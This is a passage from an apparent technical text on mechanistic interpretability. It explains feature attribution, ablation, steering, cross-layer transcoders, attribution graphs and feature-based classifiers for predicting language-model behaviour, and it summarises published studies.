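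### Gradient attribution

Gradients bring the later layers into the estimate. The researcher chooses a number m that describes the output, such as the logit of one answer minus the logit of another, and computes its gradient g with respect to the activation. The gradient gives the rate at which m changes as the activation moves slightly in any direction. The estimated contribution of a feature is

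attribution = a × (g · d)

This is the direct-effect formula with g in place of Wₜ. One forward pass and one backward pass give g, and each feature then requires only a dot product.

Templeton and colleagues used attributions to study a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that fires on functions that add numbers. When the model worked out the result of code containing such a function, this feature had one of the ten strongest attributions. They then set the feature to five times its maximum activation on code that multiplies 1 by 2. Claude answered 3 and explained that the function returns a sum.

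Attribution assumes the slope stays the same down to an activation of zero. Suppose m rises by 1 per unit of activation until the activation reaches 3, then stays flat. At an activation of 4 the slope is zero, so the attribution is zero, although removing the feature would lower m by 3. A shortlist based on gradients can miss features like this one.

### Ablation

Ablation avoids the assumption about slopes by actually removing the feature:

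h′ = h − a·d

The rest of the model then runs on h′, and the researcher records how the output changes. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) keeps the rest of the activation fixed, including the part the dictionary failed to rebuild, so any change comes from the feature alone. In the example with the flat slope, ablation gives the correct answer of 3.

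Each ablation takes a separate run of the later layers, so testing thousands of features on many prompts is slow. Ablating a feature also has no effect on the output for prompts where the feature is inactive, because there is nothing to remove.

### Steering across a range of strengths

Steering can test a feature on prompts where it is inactive. One way is to add a fixed amount c of its direction:

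h′ = h + c·d

Another is to *clamp* the feature, which means setting its activation to a chosen value α:

h′ = h + (α − a)·d

Ablating a feature means clamping it to zero. Researchers usually steer at every token of the prompt and the response, then compare the generated text with the model's normal output.

Whether c is large depends on the length of the residual stream vector. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured average lengths of about 1,577 in a layer of Qwen3 1.7B, 772 in Gemma 2 2B and 35 in Llama 3.1 8B. A strength of 10 is therefore a large change in Llama but a very small one in Qwen.

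They also showed why one strength isn't enough. One Qwen feature fires most strongly on text such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions", so they labelled it "AI self-disclaimer". If the label also described the feature's effect, strengthening it should keep the disclaimers or add more. They tried five strengths on questions about the model's identity:

| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
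|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

At a strength of +500, many answers had a contemplative tone instead ("I ponder on the nature of thought"), but only 12 of 96 answers passed a check for repetition and variety, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. Steering a similar feature in Gemma at −200 left the text about as varied as normal. Disclaimers fell from 97% to 61% of answers, and the share written in a collective "we" voice rose from 6% to 100%. The Gemma feature's label describes the text on which it fires but doesn't cover the shift to "we".

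Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 top-ranked Qwen features and found no other clean switch of this kind. Their search can't establish how common such switches are, because Qwen's text had often already degenerated at the strengths where a switch might appear. Standard checks for broken text, which test for very short answers and repeated words, can miss this degeneration. At some settings they detected no failures even though the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal.

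### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

The claim that a feature causes a behaviour can mean several things:

- **Necessity:** removing the feature makes the behaviour less likely on prompts where it would otherwise occur. Ablation tests this.
- **Sufficiency:** adding the feature produces the behaviour on prompts where it would otherwise not occur. Steering tests this.
- **Specificity:** changing the feature affects this behaviour and little else, and equally large changes in other directions don't have the same effect. Testing this takes unrelated prompts and control directions.

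If a feature is sufficient for a behaviour at the strengths it normally reaches, a forecaster who sees it active has reason to expect the behaviour. Seeing a necessary feature inactive is a reason not to expect the behaviour.

The best-known steering experiment is a test of sufficiency. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet whose strongest activations were nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they clamped it to ten times its maximum activation, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. They had labelled the feature using only texts on which it fires, which didn't include this prompt, so this was a successful prediction from the label in a new setting. The experiment doesn't test necessity, and it is weak evidence about what the feature does at ordinary strengths, because the clamped value was far above any activation in the texts they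 had collected.

They also raised and lowered another feature, which fires on many kinds of mistakes in code, including division by zero, but not on a typo in an English sentence. When they clamped it to three times its maximum on correct code, Claude made up an error message. When they clamped it to minus five times its maximum on code with a bug, Claude gave the output the code would have produced without the bug. The negative clamp comes closer to a test of necessity, but it isn't ablation, because it pushes the feature below zero and real feature activations are never negative.

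Templeton and colleagues use "specificity" differently, to describe whether the concept is present in the text when the feature fires. Changing a feature that is highly specific in this sense can still have broad side effects.

### Why a detector may not control the behaviour

*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) uses the term *predict/control discrepancy* for cases where the best direction for predicting a behaviour isn't the best one for changing it. The simplest cause is correlation. A feature may track something that usually accompanies the behaviour, just as some features predict a model's errors without causing them.

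Wattenberg and Viégas describe a subtler cause with a hypothetical example. Suppose that a layer gives each token some information about the previous one:

new vector = t(now) + A·t(previous)

Here A is a rotation. If v is the direction for toxic content, a toxic current word contributes v, and a toxic previous word contributes Av. A dictionary could learn both as separate features for the same concept. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on the last token of each prompt, which is usually a harmless word such as "the". The probe learns Av and may predict toxic replies well. But if the model's next word depends mainly on v, subtracting Av will hardly make the replies less toxic. Nobody has shown that this happens in real models, though attention does copy information between tokens in a similar way.

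Detection and control may also have to happen at different points in the text. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) gives the example of a model choosing between "he" and "she". A method can detect the pronoun from the activations at the pronoun itself, but to change it, the method has to act earlier, when the activations are identical for both continuations. A gradient can be useful there because it shows which change would make "she" more likely.

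Drechsel and Herbold compared directions computed from activations and from gradients on 15 tasks in ten models with up to 9 billion parameters. Directions based on average activations were best at detection, and gradient-based ones were best at changing the output. Even when both kinds were applied to activations, directions from averaged gradients had roughly twice the effect of directions from averaged activations.

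SAE features had the smallest average effect of any method. They changed the target token's probability by about 5 percentage points, or 7.5 when Drechsel and Herbold selected the features at the earlier token, so the choice of token explains only part of the gap. The design also put SAEs at a disadvantage, because Drechsel and Herbold chose features and layers by how well they detected the concept, while the gradient methods learn directly from the target token's probability, which is what the test measures. The results show that features that detect a concept well often have little effect on the output, but a dictionary may contain other features with a larger effect.

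Arad and colleagues found something similar within a single dictionary, where few features had both high input and high output scores. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, compared ways of making models mention simple topics such as coffee or yoga. Changes made with SAE features were nearly at right angles to changes made through the final matrix, even when both worked. They suspect that SAE features tend to represent earlier tokens, while the final matrix relates to the next one. Labels were also a problem, as one feature labelled as references to coffee was sometimes about beans.

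### AxBench

The largest of these comparisons is by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*. They drew 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's feature labels for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. A language model wrote 144 training examples per concept for the methods that need them. To test steering, the researchers had Gemma respond to ordinary instructions, and a language model scored each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

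score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, so a method can't do well by repeating the concept in broken text. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on ten instructions per concept, which gave 70,000 responses per steering method at each layer. They used half of the instructions to pick the strength and the other half to measure the result.

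The table gives averages over the four layers. Detection is the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5:

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen by examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
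| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights, and ReFT-r1 trains one direction to both detect and produce the concept. Difference in means subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it, and it beat SAEs on both tests. The last two rows show that good detection doesn't guarantee good steering. Probes were among the best detectors but steered worse than SAEs. Choosing the SAE feature that best separated the training examples raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but didn't improve steering.

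Wu and colleagues attributed part of SAEs' poor result to Neuronpedia's labels, which often describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. Arad and colleagues blamed the choice of features and dropped those with low output scores. With their strictest filter, SAEs scored 0.546 and 0.470 in the two layers of Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in AxBench. The filter accounts for only part of this gain, since their unfiltered features already scored 0.293 and 0.387. It raised those scores by factors of 1.9 and 1.2, but it also removes the harder cases from the average.

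### What changed the result in 2026

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the labels. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each question with its topics, and looked for features that fire often in posts with a particular tag and rarely in others. They dropped tags with too few posts and features with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches. The two designs differ in several ways:

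| | AxBench | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Random sample of Neuronpedia labels | Stack Exchange tags with a well-matched feature |
| Intervention | Adds the direction | Clamps the feature |
| Strength | Best of 14 for each concept | Best of 20 for each feature and tag |
| Layers of Gemma 2 9B | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |
| SAE steering | Far below LoRA | Close to LoRA on several forums |

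Prompting still did better than SAEs in both studies.

Tuning the strength doesn't seem to explain the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used a single strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing a strength for each concept. Clamping is also an unlikely explanation, because 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels scored about as badly in the new set-up as in AxBench. Neither using less sparse dictionaries nor leaving out the output score made much difference.

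That leaves the choice of features and labels. The features that matched a tag steered better than random ones, even when the judge used their old Neuronpedia labels. The new labels were also easier targets, since prompting scored higher with them too. Jørgensen and Hansen tested only concepts for which they had found a good match, whereas AxBench had to steer towards whatever concepts were in its sample.

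The studies test different things. AxBench shows that someone who picks a feature at random and trusts its automatic label should expect weak steering. Jørgensen and Hansen show that for some common topics, a label based on labelled text correctly predicts what the feature does. Their result is encouraging for forecasting because they chose the features mainly by when they fire. It also matters less here that steering performs worse than prompting, since a forecaster steers to test a label, not to control the model.

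The best-matching feature may represent only part of a concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking features by their statistical scores alone isn't the best strategy. Features whose directions are close to that of a linear probe tend to steer about equally well, which suggests that feature splitting has divided the concept among them. Using these features together requires knowing how their effects combine.

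### When several features change at once

The dictionary adds features together to rebuild an activation, but their effects on the output don't have to add up. They are certain to do so only if everything the model computes afterwards is linear, apart from a constant. Take two features, both with an activation of 4, and two ways in which a later layer might combine them:

| Later computation | Both present | Only one present | Neither present |
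|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 5) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| The smaller of a₁ + a₂ and 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

In the first row, ablating either feature lowers the result by 3. Adding the two effects predicts a drop of 6, but ablating both lowers it by only 3. In the second row, ablating either one does nothing, so each looks irrelevant, yet ablating both lowers the result by 4. The *interaction* between two features measures the difference:

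interaction = m(both) − m(only 1) − m(only 2) + m(neither)

It is 3 in the first row, where the features need each other, and −4 in the second, where either can replace the other.

In Qwen, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a pattern similar to the second row. Subtracting 500 units of any one of three features, which relate to philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder, left recipes and repair instructions intact. When they subtracted all three together, 7 of 72 answers kept the layout of a recipe but had meaningless codes in place of the content. The same happened in 6 of 2,400 answers with random directions that changed the activations by a similar amount, and in none of 360 with five other sets of three features. The effect therefore seems specific to these three features, though seven cases is a small number. Subtracting 1,000 units of the philosophy feature alone, about as large a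 change as subtracting the three together, produced this effect in 1 of 90 answers.

In October 2026, Ma and colleagues measured interactions more systematically. They studied six behaviours, such as subject–verb agreement and recalling facts, in each of three models, giving 18 settings. On each prompt they took the 16 most active features and removed random subsets of them. They used 256 subsets to fit two formulas for the output and another 128 to test the formulas. One formula has a constant and an effect for each feature. The other adds a term for each of the 120 pairs of features.

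Each formula's score is its *rank fidelity*, the rank correlation between the predicted and the real effects of the held-out subsets. Formulas with only single effects averaged 0.978. Adding pairs improved the score in all 18 settings and raised the average to 0.996. The effects of removing features that are already active therefore mostly add up.

The effects of removing single features predict the result of removing several partly because of the directions the dictionary learned. Ma and colleagues compared the chosen features with rotated directions that span the same space. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral 7B, single effects left about 2% of the variation unexplained with the learned features and 12% with the rotated directions, and the learned features did better in every setting. But good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good predictions. Among six dictionaries for Gemma 3 1B, the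 reconstruction error on a prompt had almost no relation to how well single effects predicted the result of removing several features.

Steering was much less predictable. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering directions for Llama 3.1 8B and tested 1,024 combinations of them on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. Single effects gave a rank fidelity of only 0.587. Adding pairs raised it to 0.779 but still left 39% of the variation unexplained. This is probably because steering pushes activations further from their usual values, where a linear approximation is less accurate. In the ablation experiments, removing only half of each feature's contribution made single effects more accurate in eight of nine settings.

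Measuring every pair also takes a lot of compute, since 100 active features form 4,950 pairs. Ma and colleagues fitted the formulas separately for each prompt in the 18 settings, so a forecaster who has measured a feature's effect on one prompt still has to check whether it is the same on others.

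## Tracing features across layers to explain one output

Ablating or steering a feature can show that it affects the output, but not how. To explain an answer, researchers have to trace features through the layers, from the prompt to the output token. The main tool for this is the *attribution graph*, a diagram that shows which features were active on one prompt and how much each contributed to the others and to the output.

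### Why one dictionary isn't enough

A sparse autoencoder describes the activation at one point in the model, but not how the model computes the next activation from it. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames just before an MLP layer and another feature just after it. If ablating the first feature on one prompt stops the second from activating, we still don't know whether English surnames would also activate the second, or whether Polish surnames always do.

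The neurons between SAE features in different layers make it hard to trace how one feature affects another. A typical feature involves a very large number of these neurons, and each applies a ReLU to the sum of its inputs. One feature's effect on a later one therefore depends on which other features are active, and a gradient or an ablation measures that effect only for one model input.

Researchers can still draw graphs with SAEs. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) linked SAE features into causal graphs of particular behaviours. They also made a classifier generalise better by ablating features that a person had judged irrelevant to its task. Feature graphs can be fairly small. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that about 100 features explain most of Pythia 70M's behaviour on subject–verb agreement, while it takes about 1,500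 neurons to explain half of it. But the connections in such graphs hold only for the inputs on which they were measured.

### Transcoders

A *transcoder* avoids this problem by taking the place of the MLP layer. It has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it reads the layer's input x and learns to predict the layer's output:

z = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

TC(x) = W_d z + b_d

L = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

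The detectors read from the residual stream, and the transcoder adds the directions back to it. With transcoders in place of the MLP layers, no neurons lie between a feature s and a feature t in a later layer. On the same token, the direct contribution of s to t is

contribution = zₛ × (dₛ · eₜ)

where dₛ is the direction of s and eₜ is the detector of t. The activation zₛ depends on the prompt, but the dot product comes from the weights alone and is the same on every prompt.

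Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 transcoder features and 50 SAE features from Pythia 410M without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. Transcoders also did about as well as SAEs or better on sparsity and accuracy. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that Lieberum and colleagues found transcoders strictly worse than SAEs for the MLP output across six layers of Gemma 2 2B.

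Models often strengthen the same feature over several layers, and a separate transcoder for each layer has to learn it again every time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore used a *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT). Each of its features reads from one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(Wₑ(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = W(1→ℓ) · a(1) + W(2→ℓ) · a(2) + … + W(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

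Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, ŷ(ℓ) is the prediction for that layer's MLP output y(ℓ), and W(k→ℓ) contains the directions that features in layer k write to layer ℓ. The loss is

L = Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖wᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

The first sum covers all layers and the second covers all features. The length ‖wᵢ‖ is computed from all of a feature's directions together, and c is a constant. The tanh function rises steadily at first and then levels off at 1, so the penalty discourages weak features but barely shrinks strong ones.

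On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from separate transcoders for each layer had a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reduced this path to features in layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, and that training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,800 hours. They trained CLTs with up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024.

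### Building the graph

The researchers first replace every MLP layer with its reconstruction from the CLT, which gives a *replacement model*. Attention and normalisation are still nonlinear, so the researchers freeze them. They run the original model on the prompt, record how much each attention head took from each token and the numbers by which the model divided the residual stream, and treat these values as constants. A head with a fixed attention pattern is linear because it only multiplies vectors by a matrix and adds them up.

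The method then adds an *error term* for each token and layer, equal to the original MLP output minus the reconstruction. These terms restore the original activations and output exactly. Because they guarantee a match on this prompt, the match is not evidence that the explanation is right.

The only nonlinearity left is each feature's own threshold, so the effect of feature s on feature t is

edge = aₛ × (dₛ · J eₜ)

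The matrix J combines every route from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. With a CLT, the edge is a sum of terms, one for each layer that s writes to before t. Edges also start at the prompt's tokens and at the error terms, and some end at the logits. The edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold is applied.

As a made-up example, suppose that a "say Austin" feature, meaning one that promotes the token "Austin", receives 2 from a "Texas" feature, 1 from a "say a capital" feature and 1 from an error term. Its activation is 4, and half of it comes from "Texas". If the logit for "Austin" gets 80% of its input from "say Austin" and 20% directly from "Texas", the total influence of "Texas" on the answer is

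0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

The error term's influence is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. For a full graph, let A be the matrix of these shares. The influence over paths of every length is then

A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The shares use the absolute size of each edge, so this number measures how important a feature is but not whether it promotes or suppresses the answer.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. A person then labels the remaining features and groups those with the same role on this prompt into a *supernode*. For example, three features that fire on the word "Digital" in different contexts can be grouped when the model is writing an acronym, because only the word's first letter matters. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues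 (2025) applied the method to Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and report that when it works, the overall picture is usually clear within one or two hours.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by working out the state first or by using a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found both paths in the graph. On the longer path, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and these and a group labelled "say a capital" together activate "say Austin" features. Other edges go directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

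If the answer depends on the "Texas" step, replacing Texas with another state should produce that state's capital. To find features for California, the team ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, and got a graph of the same shape. When they inhibited the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". They also changed the answer by swapping in places that aren't US states, though some of these swaps needed a stronger intervention.

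The team tested other parts of the graph by setting feature activations below zero. Inhibiting "Dallas" this way weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and Haiku output other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" led to answers that weren't capitals.

Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring any of these effects, so the answer "Sacramento" counts as a successful prediction about an intervention. The changes in other features are weaker evidence because the team holds the MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer during these tests. This guarantees that direct effects before that layer match the graph, but it doesn't guarantee the model's final answer.

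### Reading a rhyme before the line is written

Some features are active well before the model writes the word they stand for. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", its most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They traced "rabbit" back to the line break, where features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. Someone who read the features there would have had two candidates for the second line's last word before Haiku began the line.

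These features also influence the choice of words in between, such as "like", which leads up to "a starving rabbit". When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The team also injected "rabbit" or "green" features into a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time.

That figure measures how well the features control the line, not how often someone reading them would correctly guess the line's last word. The team found features for a later word in only about half of the poems they studied. In the others, the CLT may have lacked a feature for the word, or Haiku may not have represented the word in advance, so a forecaster learns little from finding no such feature active.

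### How closely the graph matches the model

A stricter test leaves out the error terms and lets attention run normally. Errors from one layer then change the input to the next and can build up. Ameisen and colleagues tried this on their 18-layer model, using prompts where the model predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest cases. With the largest CLT, the replacement model's most likely token matched the original model's on about half of the prompts. Haiku's largest CLT had a higher reconstruction error (21.7% compared with 11.5%), so its replacement model may match less often.

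The *replacement score* is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error terms, so a partial explanation still counts. In the made-up example, it is 0.8 if "Texas" and "say a capital" trace back entirely to the prompt. On one prompt for the 18-layer model, the CLT scored 0.61 and separate transcoders scored 0.37. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), Gemma Scope's transcoders scored higher than the same number of the model's own neurons, but TopK transcoders didn't.

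Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs against the original model by ablating every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. The rank correlation between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of ablating it was 0.72. They also perturbed the original model and the frozen, error-corrected version in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the two models diverged much more over the following layers, so long chains in a graph are less reliable than short ones.

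A transcoder can also produce the right output by a different mechanism from the model's. An example on Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for this research, uses the absolute value of a number, which two neurons can compute as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Suppose the inputs are pairs of numbers, and (3, −4) recurs often in the training data. Applying the rule to each number takes two active features, but a single feature for this pair can produce (3, 4). The sparsity penalty favours the single feature, as it did with French recipes, so it pushes the transcoder towards memorising the pair instead of learning the rule.

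CLTs have a related fault. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model that a CLT can rewrite a multi-step chain as a sum of single steps, and that common sparsity penalties encourage this. An early feature can write directly to a late layer, so the features in between don't need to be active. In the Dallas case, this would connect "Dallas" directly to "Austin" and hide "Texas". A graph without an intermediate step is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use one.

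### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published, including the Dallas and rabbit examples, are successes.

Attention causes many of the failures. Freezing the attention pattern preserves the information each head moved, but not why the head moved it. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended, with the options 1776, 1945 and 1865, and Haiku correctly chose B, 1945. According to the graph, the answer came from a feature that fires on the text after "(B)". The graph doesn't show how Haiku identified 1945 as the right year.

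Error terms can also hide the important part of the computation. In one example, Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for password-stealing software. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to its source. Ameisen and colleagues think this happened because the prompt was so unlike typical text. The graphs are likely to be least complete for unusual prompts, which are often the ones forecasters care about most.

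The standard graph also leaves out inactive features, although an answer can depend on a feature that another one has switched off. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To find the "can't answer" features, the team had to compare prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

### Adding attention to the graph

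Attention depends on how well one token's query matches an earlier token's key. If each token's vector is a sum of features, the score for this match is a sum over pairs of features, one from each token:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼ (W_Q dᵢ) · (W_K dⱼ)

An attention head uses the matrices W_Q and W_K to compute queries and keys. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through interactions between pairs of features, one on the query token and one on the key token, and adds these interactions to attribution graphs. If each token has 100 active features, there are 10,000 feature pairs for each head and each pair of tokens.

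Other researchers replace the attention layer itself. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduced Lorsa, which uses many small heads that each write along a single direction. The research group OpenMOSS combined Lorsa with transcoders, and Neuronpedia now offers the resulting graphs for Qwen3 1.7B. The graphs show which pairs of features contributed most to where each Lorsa head attends.

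*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) trains a transcoder for attention in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. For heads with outputs x₁ to xₕ, it computes

z = σ([W₁x₁, …, Wₕxₕ] + bₑ)

and predicts the output of the whole attention layer as W_d z + b_d. Each head has its own encoder, which keeps the heads' features separate. But the encoders read each head's output after the head has already attended somewhere, so these features can show what a head contributed but not why it attended there.

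Two other papers apply the graphs to new targets. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends them to a version of Gemma 3 that also takes images. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), the graph ends at the score of a linear probe instead of a logit. This could help forecasters with behaviours that aren't expressed in a single token.

### A layer map of language choice

Unlike an attribution graph, which follows many features on one prompt, *Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) follows one activation over hundreds of prompts to find the layers where a model's output language becomes fixed. Qian and Scherrer chose sentences that Gemma 3 4B translates well in one direction and badly in another. They copied the last token's residual stream vector from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied the vector from an unrelated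 sentence.

In one set of tests, the good run translated into English and the bad one into another language. Copying the vector at layer 16 of 34 usually switched the output to English. The vector from an unrelated sentence worked just as well, so at that depth the vector supplied the language but not the content. It supplied the content one layer later. On a multiple-choice reading test, copying the right vector gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while accuracy with an unrelated vector stayed close to chance. Gemma selected a specific language other than English only at around layer 24. Qian and Scherrer found the same order in Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, though at different depths.

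The switch to English behaved like a single direction, but no set of SAE features reproduced it. SAE features represented a later distinction between related languages, but changing it at the last token had no effect on the language Gemma wrote. A graph made only of SAE features could therefore miss the switch to English and give too much weight to the later distinction.

### From one prompt to others

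The dot product between one feature's direction and another's detector is the same on every prompt, so these products could in principle be used to find general rules. However, Ameisen and colleagues found many strong connections between features that never fire together. Giving more weight to pairs that fire together removes much of this interference, but it also hides cases where one feature stops another from firing.

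The best evidence that a mechanism carries over to other prompts comes from arithmetic. One Haiku feature fires when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active in tables of astronomical measurements and in journal citations, where the volume number and the journal's founding year determine the publication year. When they replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9 in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

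Other mechanisms carry over only partly from one prompt to another. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 multilingual features, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all of them, probably because of feature splitting. A forecast based on one "say 'during'" feature would therefore miss some of these cases.

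Mechanisms can also differ between models. Several groups have rebuilt the method for open models, as Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) applied it to Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The larger models completed more than half of the couplets with a rhyme and often identified the rhyme early. However, they seldom worked backwards from it to write the line, so a prediction that they would use Haiku's mechanism would usually have been wrong.

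In the same study, Hanna and Ameisen generalised from a few graphs they had studied by hand. They wrote a rule for finding features that represent a later word, then tested these features on a whole dataset. For example, after "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" only if "accountant" comes next. On prompts that needed "an", setting the features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it much more likely. On prompts that needed "a", which is more common, the same changes had almost no effect. Graphs for "an" alone would have suggested that these features matter equally for both articles.

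A single graph is therefore most useful for forming a hypothesis about related prompts. The Dallas graph suggests that Haiku finds the capital for other cities by first identifying their states, and the Oakland graph has the same form. But Haiku also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin, and it might rely more on the "Texas" step for a less famous city. Testing the hypothesis would require interventions on prompts about many cities, including some where Haiku gives the wrong answer.

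## Predicting behaviour on new prompts

Attribution graphs take too long to read for the thousands of prompts a model receives in use. A classifier is a faster way to predict behaviour. A researcher runs the model on many prompts, records which features are active and what the model does, and trains the classifier to predict the behaviour from the features. The classifier can then score a new prompt before the model answers it.

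The same examples can also train simpler predictors, such as a linear probe on the raw activations. Learning features is worth the extra work only if they predict behaviour better than these simpler methods, and in most comparisons so far they don't.

### Building and testing the classifier

The researcher first defines the behaviour precisely enough to label every outcome. Wrong answers are easy to label on a multiple-choice exam with an answer key, but manipulation is much harder to label, and inconsistent labels make any forecast look worse than it is.

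The next step is to record feature activations while the model processes the prompt, before it generates an answer. Features recorded during the answer may only reflect what the model has already done, so they are useful for monitoring but not for forecasting.

A prompt of 200 tokens produces 200 sets of feature activations, but the classifier needs a single set. Many researchers use the last token's activations, since attention can move information there from the rest of the prompt. Another option is *max-pooling*, which takes each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. This keeps a feature that fired only once, but a long prompt has more chances to produce a stray high value.

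A dictionary usually has far more features than there are labelled prompts, so a classifier that uses all of them can fit the training data by coincidence. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, therefore score each feature by

|average activation with the behaviour − average activation without it|

and keep the k features with the highest scores. Logistic regression then combines their activations f into a probability:

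p = 1 / (1 + e^−(c + w₁f₁ + … + wₖfₖ))

Training sets the weights w and the constant c. The researcher has to choose the features using only the training prompts, because choosing them using the test prompts would make the classifier look better than it is.

The test should include new prompts from the same source and prompts from a different distribution, such as those in another language. It should compare the features with the main alternatives: a linear probe, the model's own output probabilities, and a classifier that reads only the text. The text-only classifier shows how well the wording alone predicts the behaviour. It commonly uses TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives more weight to those that few other texts contain.

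*Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, by Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, sets nine tasks on models' written reasoning, some of which involve predicting what the model will do next. On six of the nine, simple methods (probes or TF-IDF classifiers) did better than language models that read the reasoning.

### AUROC, calibration and rare behaviour

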